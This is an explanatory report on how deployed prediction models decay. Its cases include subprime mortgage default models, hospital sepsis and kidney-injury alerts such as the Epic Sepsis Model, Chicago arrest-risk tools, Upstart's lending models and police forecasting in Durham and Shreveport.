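Subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers with recent credit problems. *Securitization* means turning such loans into securities that a lender can sell to investors, who then bear the losses if borrowers default. The share of new US subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue that this increase changed how much risk a given credit score implied.

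An investor can verify some of what a lender learns about an applicant, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Economists call this *hard information*. *Soft information* is what an outsider can't verify, such as a loan officer's suspicion that the applicant's job is insecure or that the appraiser has inflated the home's value. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives upcoming expenses as another example. Finding this out takes time, but a lender that keeps its loans will often think it worthwhile because it loses money on every default.

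A lender that sells its loans has much less reason to collect soft information about applicants. Investors can base their price only on hard information, so two loans that look the same on paper fetch the same price. If the lender discovers that an applicant will probably default, it can make the loan anyway and sell it. Investors expect this and pay less for all such loans, so a lender that screened carefully would earn nothing extra for doing so. In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, lenders stop collecting soft information once the chance of having to keep a loan is low enough.

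Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want the same size of loan, and 30 of them would default. The lender identifies 20 of those 30 through interviews and rejects them, so it makes 80 loans, of which 10 default. A default model fitted to those loans estimates a 12.5% default rate for such borrowers. If the lender stops interviewing, all 100 applicants get loans and 30% default. The applicants and the model's inputs are the same as before, so this concept shift among borrowers comes entirely from the way the lender chooses them.

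Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans on average. Its inputs included the borrower's credit score, the ratio of the loan to the home's value, the interest rate and whether the borrower had documented their income. They then used the model, without refitting it, to predict default within two years on loans made from 2001 to 2006, when lenders securitized about 70% on average.

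| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The predicted default rate halved between 2001 and 2004, while average credit scores rose from 611 to 639. Actual defaults fell much less, so the model's predictions were becoming less reliable as it rated borrowers safer. The shortfall for 2006 loans is probably an underestimate, because the data stopped in May 2008, before some of those loans were two years old.

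The model under-predicted most among borrowers with low credit scores and large loans relative to the home's value, where soft information should matter most. For 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller for borrowers whose credit scores were 70 points higher. With separate models refitted each year, the shortfall on 2006 loans was 20.1 points for borrowers with little or no documentation and 9.8 points for those with full documentation. On loans from 2001 and 2002, the two groups did not differ significantly.

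The fall in house prices explains only part of the model's error. It can't account for the early errors, because national prices did not drop below their level of two years before until August 2007. Borrowers from 2004 had no such fall in their first two years, and the model still missed more than half of their defaults. For the later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. When the model was refitted each year, this information reduced the shortfall from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans. House prices therefore account for more than half of the error left after refitting in 2006, the worst year, but well under half in 2005.

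Two other results support the argument about lenders. Rajan and colleagues ran the same kind of test on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization expanded rapidly, and found an average error of under one point, which was not significantly different from zero. The credit score and the ratio of loan to home value also explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 but 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders had stopped adjusting their rates for anything else they knew. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default.

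The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Nobody can observe soft information in the data, and Rajan and colleagues had no figures on how much each lender securitized, so other trends of those years may have contributed. They do make a good case against one such trend, cheaper funding that let lenders accept riskier borrowers. If lenders had knowingly taken on a wider range of risks, interest rates should have varied more among borrowers with the same credit score, but they varied less.

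Recalibrating the model would not have fixed it, because its predictions also became worse at explaining who defaulted. Rajan and colleagues measured this with a statistic that allows for predictions that are too low across the board, and it fell from 7% on the training loans to 3% in 2001 and 1% in 2006. Refitting the model each year helped more, reducing the average shortfall in its predictions from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans. These results overstate the benefit of refitting, because the refitted model for 2006 learned from 2005 loans, whose two-year outcomes were not complete until 2007.

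Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history would probably make such a model worse, because it mixes loans from before and after lenders changed their behaviour. A longer history helped in most of the medical data that Zhou and colleagues tested. The findings are compatible, because the cancer model learned from old records how to predict without codes that later disappeared, while old mortgage records reflected a kind of screening that lenders had largely given up. So a developer has to know what changed before deciding how much history to keep, and a comparison of retraining policies on consumer loans would be a poor guide for a hospital.

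### Kidney injury, delirium and sepsis

The nine-year study of kidney-injury models that Guan and colleagues describe is *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017). Davis and colleagues used common regression and machine learning methods to train the seven models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, but all seven models came to overestimate risk.

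Over the period, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury in hospital fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would overstate the risk by about a quarter. If the rate had been the only change, this would be a label shift, and the hospitals could correct it by multiplying each patient's predicted odds by 0.79. But the patients were also getting older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. Models that treat age and these conditions as risk factors would have raised their predictions while the true rate was falling.

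The regression models increasingly overestimated risk over the years, while the overestimates from the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees, stayed small and stable. Davis and colleagues link the general overestimate to the falling injury rate, and the growing differences between methods to changes in how patients' characteristics related to injury. They recommend updating a model when its performance starts to drop quickly, instead of only once or twice a year on a fixed schedule.

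Machine learning models do not always keep their calibration longer than logistic regression. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), a thesis that also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, Davis found that a form of logistic regression drifted about as little as the random forest. This form penalises large coefficients so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one feature. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of forecasting methods, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression was better calibrated on later patients. Its calibration slope was about 1, which means that its predictions were spread correctly between low and high risks. Random forests and boosted trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93, so their high predictions were somewhat too high and their low ones too low. The evidence does not show that any one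 type of model holds up best over time, and the model that keeps ranking patients by risk well for longest may not be the one that stays calibrated longest.

Calibration can get much worse than it did for kidney injury. EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* compares its predictions with actual deaths for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8% but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, nearly three times the actual rate. A surgeon whose patients died at twice the national rate would still have looked better than the model predicted.

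The Covid-19 pandemic was an obvious test for hospital models. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports how models performed through it at two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. The researchers, several of whom work for the hospital software company Dedalus, trained separate models at each hospital to predict delirium (sudden confusion), sepsis and kidney injury. The training data ended in 2017 at Nürtingen and 2018 at Bad Oeynhausen, and the test data ran to 2021. AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 and did not change significantly from year to year.

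Alerts nevertheless became much more common at Nürtingen. The sepsis model flagged 11.9% of hospital stays in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although the share of patients with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Even if the model had caught every case, only about 14% of its alerts would have been correct in 2018, and fewer than 10% in 2021. Delirium alerts rose from 10.8% of stays to 15.4%. The increase began before the pandemic, and the researchers think the growing number of observations in each patient's record probably caused it. Alert rates at Bad Oeynhausen barely changed.

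The researchers nevertheless conclude that the models remained as useful as before, based on a measure called *net benefit*. This measure adds up the cases a model catches and subtracts its false alarms, which are given less weight when the alert threshold is lower. The Nürtingen sepsis model raised an alert at a predicted risk of 2.67%. At that threshold, about 36 false alarms cancel out one caught case, so five extra false alarms per 100 patients reduce net benefit as much as one missed case per about 730 patients. This weighting may be reasonable for a deadly condition, but it leaves out the possibility that staff who see more false alarms will start to ignore the true ones.

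Calibration drifted for delirium and sepsis at Nürtingen and slightly for sepsis at Bad Oeynhausen, but not for kidney injury at either hospital. The researchers suggest that the labels may explain this. They identified kidney injury from laboratory values, but sepsis and delirium from the codes that staff assign at discharge, which depend on coding habits. Diagnoses of delirium at Bad Oeynhausen had risen sharply when the hospital made an effort to recognise it, so the researchers left out that hospital's records from before 2017. The change would have affected a model launched there in 2016. The researchers also made the task easier than it would be on the ward by scoring each patient at the end of the stay, when the record was complete, and counting an alert as correct even if it came after the condition had begun.

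*Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023) also reports that a model for Covid-19 patients remained accurate through the Delta and Omicron variants. An index of calibration error rose from 0.02 in the first wave to 0.08 and then 0.12, but the change was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for Omicron ran from 0.04 to 0.47, so the data could not rule out a serious decline in calibration.

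### Arrest among Chicago birth cohorts

In criminal justice, Montana, Nagin, Neil and Sampson's *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023) used data from a project that has followed more than 1,000 Chicago children since the mid-1990s. The researchers trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict whether someone would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. When they applied these models to people born in the mid-1990s, the predicted risk of arrest was too high. This happened with every type of model and set of predictors they tried, in all racial groups, and among the people at highest risk.

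Sampson has given two figures for the size of the error. Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models used in criminal justice* reports a maximum, "up to nearly 90 percent". Sampson's 2026 essay in the policy journal Vital City gives "more than 50%" for tools built on a particular set of characteristics, including family poverty, low self-control, being male and having a single parent. The figures are compatible because both compare predictions from the older group with actual arrests in the younger one. If the police arrested 20 people in every 100, an overprediction of 50% would mean a forecast of 30, and one of 90% a forecast of 38.

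By the age of 20, people born in the mid-1990s had half the arrest rate of people born in the early to mid-1980s. A model that repeated the older group's rate would overpredict the younger group's by about 100%, so the background characteristics seem to account for some of the decline but leave at least half of the error. Changes in policing probably contributed to the decline. Drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, and arrests for disorder by almost 100%. But the younger group was less likely to use guns as adults, so behaviour seems to have changed as well.

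The link between background and arrest also changed, so this was more than a label shift. The decline was steepest among the most disadvantaged, particularly poor Black youths. A model that had learned a strong link between poverty and arrest would therefore have overestimated their risk in particular. Montana and colleagues found errors in relative as well as absolute risk, so lowering everyone's probability by the same factor would not have fully corrected the predictions.

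Frequent retraining could have helped only to a limited extent, because the outcomes take seven years to observe. The youngest members of the older group turned 24 in about 2012, the same year that people born in 1995 turned 17. An agency that fitted its tool as soon as it had complete outcomes would have started using it on a generation for whom it was already wrong. In practice, agencies can be much slower. Harvard University notes that New York City's pretrial tool dated from 2003 and stayed in use without an update until 2020. That tool predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date, though, so the Chicago results don't show how inaccurate it had become.

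The study covers a single city, and many tools in use rely more on criminal records than on childhood circumstances. Sampson reports in Vital City that the overprediction also appears among people with a juvenile arrest, which suggests that relying on criminal records doesn't remove the problem. He extends the argument from courts to employers and landlords who screen people by criminal history, and calls for models that allow the meaning of risk factors to change from one generation to the next. He doesn't call for an end to prediction, since human judges are biased too.

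### Direction, speed and type of decay

A model that nobody updates tends to keep predicting the rate it learned, so it usually overestimates an outcome that is becoming rarer and underestimates one that is becoming more common. The models overestimated arrests, kidney injuries and deaths after heart surgery, which all declined, and underestimated subprime defaults, which surged. A defendant with an inflated score may be denied bail, while an underestimate of defaults leaves investors with losses and puts borrowers in homes they can't afford.

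The speed of change varied even more. The mortgage model missed a quarter of defaults in its first year and more than three-quarters by its sixth. Kidney injuries in veterans' hospitals fell by a fifth over nine years, but the cancer models could lose accuracy within a year when the registry withdrew its codes. These differences make it hard to defend a single limit on how long models should be used, even within medicine.

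The models still ranked patients well by risk in the veterans' and German hospitals, where recalibration could correct much of the error. The mortgage models' rankings did not hold up, and the Chicago models also got relative risks wrong. In both cases, institutions had changed how they treated people with the same characteristics. Lenders had given up their interviews, and the police were making far fewer minor arrests. Hospitals change their practices too, but a kidney injury defined by a blood test depends less on policy than an arrest does. Three fields with one or two main studies each are too few to establish this pattern as a rule.

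### What back-tests leave out

A back-test can't reveal the feedback effects studied in the hospital simulations, because nobody acts on the new model's predictions. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating T-MACS, a model that helps diagnose heart problems, predicts that the model will lose accuracy partly because hospitals use it. If an earlier model already influenced the old records, as may be true of the Scottish SPARRA data, the back-test doesn't cleanly compare past and present.

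People may also change their behaviour in response to a new model. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's revised its mortgage model to rely less on credit scores, and raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%. The revised model might well do better in a back-test on loans from 2005. But if the agency had introduced it in 2005, lenders would have had a reason to make whatever loans it rated too favourably, and past records can't show what those loans would have been. The same uncertainty applies to a newer lender such as Upstart, whose model affects who gets a loan and therefore which repayment records are available to train it.

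A back-test scores the model alone, without the professional who might have caught its mistakes. The mortgage study is unusual in also examining what the experts did. The safest securities were protected by a cushion of other investments that would absorb losses first. If the rating agencies had seen the extra defaults coming, they should have required thicker cushions for the groups of loans where the old model was most wrong. Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between the size of the cushion and the size of the model's error. The agencies may have trusted their own models too much, or they may have noticed the problem and ignored it, and the loan records don't show which.

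## Observation of models in use: sepsis alerts, an AI lender and police forecasts

The records of a deployed model, unlike a back-test, reflect what happens once people act on its output. Evaluators have often found deployed models less accurate than their developers reported. A model may have been that weak since its first day in use, so this gap alone does not show that it got worse. Showing that requires scoring the same model in the same place, against the same definition of the outcome, at two different times, which few published evaluations do.

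### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that gives each hospital patient a new risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

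Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

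Epic objected to the alert setting. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, according to the company, a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

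Both sides also cited the same 183 patients with sepsis, who had set off the model's alert and had not received antibiotics in time. Wong, Otles and colleagues took the figure, out of 2,552 patients with sepsis, as evidence that the model added little to ordinary care. Epic replied that staff might otherwise have missed these patients. Both readings are fair, but staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find each one.

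A larger part of the dispute is about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic trained the model on patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

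The choice of which predictions to count can change the result a lot. In a later Michigan study, described in Becker's Hospital Review, the model identified the higher-risk patients 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a blood culture was ordered. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect a clinician's existing suspicion of sepsis. A model that learns from such inputs can score well by following doctors' suspicions, but it is little help to a doctor who does not yet suspect sepsis.

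Michigan's 0.63 therefore came from a different hospital and a stricter test than Epic's 0.76–0.83, so the drop is poor evidence that the model had worsened over time.

### One formula in eleven places

Patel and colleagues pooled the three studies of version 1 that met their criteria, covering 11 sites, and found an average AUC of 0.65. AUCs at individual sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Random differences between samples could explain almost none of this variation.

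Version 1 used the same coefficients everywhere, so most of the spread comes from differences between hospitals. Nine of the 11 results come from one hospital network, studied by one team. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at the hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One possible reason is that very sick patients have abnormal test results whether or not they have sepsis. At a hospital that treats many such patients, the model would have been weak from the first day of use.

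Patel and colleagues list drift over time among several possible reasons why Epic's models fell short of the company's figures, but a pooled average can't separate its effect from the others. The other two results, AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62, both come from Michigan. The two studies may have included some of the same patients, so their agreement may not mean that the model's performance was stable.

### The arrival of Covid-19

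The best-documented change in version 1 over time is in how often it raised alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues followed four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020 in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals' timelines by the date of each one's first Covid-19 case.

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
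|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone, which accounts for part of the rise in the last row. If the only change had been the loss of 3,525 patients who weren't setting off alerts, the same 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The obvious explanation for the other 410 alerts a day is that the remaining and newly admitted patients were sicker.

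The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues treat this episode as an example of dataset shift. The mix of patients clearly changed, but we don't know whether the model became less accurate, because Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Many of the new alerts may have been correct in the sense that the patient was in danger, since more than a quarter of patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died.

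Even correct alerts could have been a nuisance, because hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, and much of it may have been unsuitable for a patient with a virus. A hospital in that position has good reason to switch the alerts off without first checking whether the AUC has changed.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees instead of regression, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients, ideally with data from at least 35,000 visits, as Epic recommends. Epic also changed the training label to Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. Researchers infer the suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics.

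*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
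|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.7% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 2.2% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version ranked patients much better than the old one. Version 1 was still running silently, so the researchers could score both on the same visits. Version 1 had AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.84, and at the same 60% catch rate, 7% to 14% of its flags were right. This comparison is stronger than any between separate studies because the patients and the definition of sepsis are identical.

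Even with locally tuned thresholds, Michigan would have to flag roughly 19% of visits to catch 60% of cases, while MetroHealth would have to flag only about 5%. A threshold tuned for one hospital could also perform badly at another. Emory's threshold score of 37, for example, would catch far fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting infections patients already have when they arrive than those that develop during a long and complicated stay. The table is consistent with this explanation, but four systems are too few to establish it.

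Even the 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. Version 2 can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count result, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

The burden on staff also depends on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. Staff would evaluate between four and eight alerts for each true case if sepsis can occur at any point in the stay, and between 21 and 35 if it must occur within 12 hours. The shorter window is closer to what a bedside nurse needs, but the longer one may be good enough for putting a patient on a watchlist.

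Epic responded that the 2026 meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models. In *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson told TechTarget that the current sepsis model has built-in local tuning and pointed to the four-system validation. The reply is partly fair, since the pooled 0.65 describes version 1 alone. But by Epic's own count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, compared with 95 on version 2, so the old results still applied to a large number of patients.

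It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from local tuning, because Epic changed the method and the label at the same time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 without local tuning in three hospitals around Boston. Its AUC was 0.86, well within the range of the four tuned systems. Tuning might still have helped those hospitals, but the untuned model evidently performed better than version 1.

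### How the scoring rules move the result

The model's measured performance also depends heavily on how sepsis is defined. At Mass General Brigham, another Boston health system, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one locally trained copy of version 2 on 198,494 visits and compared the same scores against three common definitions. The AUC was 0.94 for the definition used in US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the CDC's surveillance definition. The 0.09 range is nearly as wide as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of the four health systems.

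The unit of measurement matters at least as much. Most studies judge a model by whole stays, as Tuttle and colleagues did to get their AUC of 0.86. They used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score at any time for everyone else. When they instead judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24. They also simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. This can suppress a correct alert that follows a false one, and the AUC dropped to 0.53.

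Other teams got better results for single predictions, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for the four tuned systems and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate results for each hour since admission, so the higher rate of sepsis soon after arrival did not raise their model's score. This probably explains some of the difference, and the lack of local tuning may explain more.

A live alert can also distort the outcome it predicts. Sepsis-3 counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, and a doctor may order both because of the alert. The patient then becomes a recorded case and the alert counts as correct. This would make a deployed model look better than it is. Vaid and colleagues simulated the opposite problem, in which successful treatment made accurate warnings look like mistakes. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alerts can distort the outcome,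 but they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to version 2, which replaced an existing alert. At Mass General Brigham and Tufts, staff could not see the scores and the AUCs were about as high, which is also reassuring.

There is little direct evidence about drift in version 2. Dutta and colleagues calculated its performance for each week from March to August 2024 and detected no decline. The model was trained on data from patients seen in the first five months of 2023, so those data were already about a year old. Six months with no detected decline can't show how well the model would perform if a new virus appeared or staff changed the way they record vital signs.

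These accuracy figures do not show whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests the Epic model has a benefit. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alerts. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and began to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would have fallen even if treatment had not improved.

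### Upstart and the pandemic economy

Lenders wait much longer than hospitals to learn outcomes, and between 2020 and 2022 the US economy changed faster than loans could mature. Upstart uses machine learning to score applicants for personal loans. Partner banks make the loans and keep some, and investors buy many of the rest. Most of the performance figures below come from Upstart.

In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022), Upstart's chief executive writes that government stimulus in 2020 led to a large fall in defaults on most types of loan, and that defaults rose sharply when the stimulus ended in late 2021. A model fitted to loans from before the pandemic would have predicted too many defaults during the stimulus, while one that had adjusted to the stimulus would have predicted too few after it ended.

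Upstart reports the effect as investors' returns. Of the quarterly batches of loans sold to institutional investors from 2018 to 2021, it expected 12 to beat their target and five to fall short. These add up to 17, although the period has only 16 quarters. Across all loans, it expected an average return of 9.8% a year against a target of about 8%. Many of the loans still had years to run, so these returns were partly Upstart's own forecasts, the accuracy of which was in question.

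Girouard's main defence is that the model still separated good borrowers from bad. In nearly two million loans, actual defaults rose steadily with Upstart's risk grade among borrowers with similar FICO credit scores, while FICO scores made little difference among borrowers with the same grade. This is a claim about discrimination (how well the model ranks borrowers by risk), but investors who bought loans at prices based on predicted defaults depend on calibration (how closely predicted default rates match actual ones). Girouard concedes that no risk model can reliably forecast major economic events, but says Upstart's is meant to react to them faster than others. Several lenders and investors were not reassured and paused or reduced their lending through the company in 2022.

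The pandemic also changed the input data for credit models. The CARES Act, the US relief law of March 2020, let many borrowers postpone payments and required lenders to keep reporting those accounts as up to date if they had been up to date before. A clean record in 2021 could therefore belong to someone who had paid every bill or to someone who had been allowed to skip several. The loan model in the invented example, which relies on missed payments, would have rated both as safe. Retraining it on loans from the stimulus period would have made matters worse, because the new data would include many people who repaid with money that later borrowers would not receive.

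One of two tools Upstart has described for coping with such changes is the Upstart Macro Index, which estimates how much the economy is raising or lowering defaults on its loans. If the index showed that defaults were running at 1.5 times their normal level, a portfolio with 9% defaults would have had 6% in normal times, and the company could attribute the difference to the economy instead of the model. The normal level is hard to determine, however, because nobody can observe the same loans in a different economy.

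The other tool, Upstart's *Parallel Timing Curve Calibration*, addresses label delay. It relies on a model that predicts the chance of default separately for each month of a loan. Six months after a new model launches, the three-year loans it approved have reached only their sixth payment, so its predictions for the other 30 months remain untested. To test them sooner, Upstart also has the new model score every older loan still outstanding on launch day. A month later, it can check the prediction for month 25 against loans that were two years old at launch, the prediction for month 11 against loans that were ten months old, and so on for the whole term. The company says this shortens the wait from three years to one month in theory, and to a few months in practice because any single month may be unusual.

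The method is a clever way to get real outcomes early, but the loans that test month 25 went to people whom an older model approved two years before and who have not defaulted since. If the new model accepts a different kind of borrower, the lender still doesn't know how its borrowers will behave in their own 25th month. This can matter a great deal, because new borrowers at the mortgage lenders that Rajan and colleagues studied became riskier while looking the same on paper.

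### Model 22

Upstart launched Model 22 in May 2025 and at first credited it with a large improvement. The *conversion rate*, roughly the share of applications that end in a loan, rose from 19% in the first quarter to 23.9% in the second. It then fell to 20.6% in the third, although applications had reached their highest level in more than three years. The company made $2.9 billion of loans that quarter, while analysts had expected $3.3 billion.

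On a call with investors in November, Girouard said the model had been "overreacting", American Banker reports in *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). Over the summer, the model had detected signs of economic stress and tightened its standards, but the signs then faded. Girouard argued that overreacting is better than underreacting because the model had corrected itself. The chief technology officer, Paul Gu, attributed the episode partly to real volatility and partly to the model's design and "sampling variance".

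A model that reacts quickly to new data is more affected by sampling variance. Suppose 1,000 loans each have a 1% chance of default in a given month. The lender should expect ten defaults, but anything from about four to 16 would be unremarkable. If its model treats 15 defaults as a 50% rise in risk, it will turn away good borrowers because of chance variation. Waiting for six months of data would make this error less likely but delay the response to a real recession. Upstart has far more than 1,000 loans, but it also divides them finely by type of borrower and month of repayment. Its problems in 2022 and 2025 are on opposite sides of this trade-off.

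An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the rest of the market. Upstart's claim that its model "overreacted" also relies on later economic signals, since repayment records could hardly have settled the matter by November. Upstart also cannot observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

On 7 April 2026 a shareholder filed a proposed class action over the episode in federal court in California, which Law360 lists as *Dunn v. Upstart Holdings, Inc. et al* (2026). It alleges that Upstart and its executives misled investors between May and November 2025 by praising Model 22 without disclosing that it frequently overreacted to bad economic news. According to the Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws*, the company overstated the model's accuracy and gave unreliable revenue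 forecasts. The complaint also emphasizes a remark on the November call that the company had "knowingly" made the model more conservative. If that is right, some of the tightening was a human decision rather than a model error.

These are the shareholders' allegations. Berger Montague, a law firm that represents investors, listed the case as pending, with a deadline of 8 June 2026 for shareholders to apply to lead it. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes it as at least the second securities suit over the company's risk algorithms. In litigation that began in 2022, a court granted part of Upstart's motion to dismiss in September 2023, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. A shareholder victory would establish what executives told investors but would reveal little about how many borrowers the model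 had misjudged. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on corporate liability, describes as ironic the fact that an AI lender got into trouble for being too cautious.

### Police forecasts in Durham, Shreveport and Plainfield

Police models have had much less scrutiny in use than sepsis alerts. One of the better-documented models is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary in north-east England developed with researchers at the University of Cambridge. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*. It is a random forest of 509 decision trees, fitted to data on about 104,000 detentions by the force between 2008 and 2012. It predicts whether a person will commit a serious offence, a less serious one or none within two years. Custody officers used the prediction as advice on whether to offer a suspect a rehabilitation programme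 instead of prosecution.

HART's training data were bound to be old by the time anyone used the model. The newest training records were for people detained in late 2012, whose two-year outcomes were not complete until late 2014. The developers then tested the model on people detained in 2013, whose outcomes were not complete until the end of 2015. Any suspect officers assessed after that test was therefore assessed at least three years after the detentions in the newest training records.

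The model put 68.5% of cases in the right category when the developers tested it on training cases that the individual trees had not seen, and 62.8% when they tested it on the 2013 cases. Some of this drop may be decay within a year, but the model may never have been able to reach 68.5% on new suspects. The first test has the same weakness as a random split, and the trees had probably also learned from other arrests of the same people. To distinguish a decline from an inflated first result, the developers would need to score a series of later years in the same way. Overall accuracy is also an awkward measure for HART, because its designers accepted more overestimates of risk to avoid underestimates.

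In Shreveport, Louisiana, RAND Corporation researchers tested whether forecasts help police reduce crime (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, 2014). Over seven months in 2012, police in some randomly chosen districts received maps of small areas where a statistical model predicted property crime. Police in the other districts used conventional maps of recent crime. Property crime did not differ significantly between the two groups.

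Because the trial was randomised, it is better evidence of a forecasting programme's effect than any before-and-after comparison, but its result has several possible explanations. With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Commanders also did not carry out the programme as planned, and their efforts varied between districts and over time. The forecasts may also have been accurate but no more useful than a map of last month's burglaries, which experienced officers could read for themselves. All of these explanations are possible even if the model had not got worse, and the trial was not designed to detect whether it had.

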